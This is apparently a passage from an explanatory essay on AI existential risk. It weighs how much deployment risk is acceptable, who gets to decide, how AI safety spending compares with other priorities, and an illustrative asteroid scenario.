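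How much risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival would rationally accept even more. An 80-year-old head of an AI company, for example, has much less time to wait than most of the people who would share the risk.

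### Whether other dangers could justify ignoring AI

Yampolskiy's list of sceptical objections includes "Something Else is More Important." Money spent on AI safety can't also buy vaccines, so we should compare how much good an extra dollar would do in each area. Spending nothing on AI safety would be right only if the first dollar spent on it did less good than the last dollar spent on everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement in which many AI experts asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

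A dangerous world can be a good reason to accept some risk from AI, but it doesn't remove the reason to make AI safer. The more we rely on AI to protect us from other dangers, the more of the remaining danger comes from AI. In the calculation above, if we build AI now, it accounts for about 10 of the 10.9 percentage points of risk. Halving the AI risk would reduce the total to 5.9%, while halving all the other remaining risks would reduce it only to 10.4%.

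An extreme emergency could make even a very risky AI system worth building. Suppose astronomers discovered an asteroid that had a 90% chance of killing everyone next year, and only a superintelligence could deflect it. Launching a superintelligence with a 50% chance of killing us would be the better bet. We might not have time to delay the launch for safety work, but we would still want engineers to do what they could before it, because cutting the risk from 50% to 40% would save 800 million lives on average.
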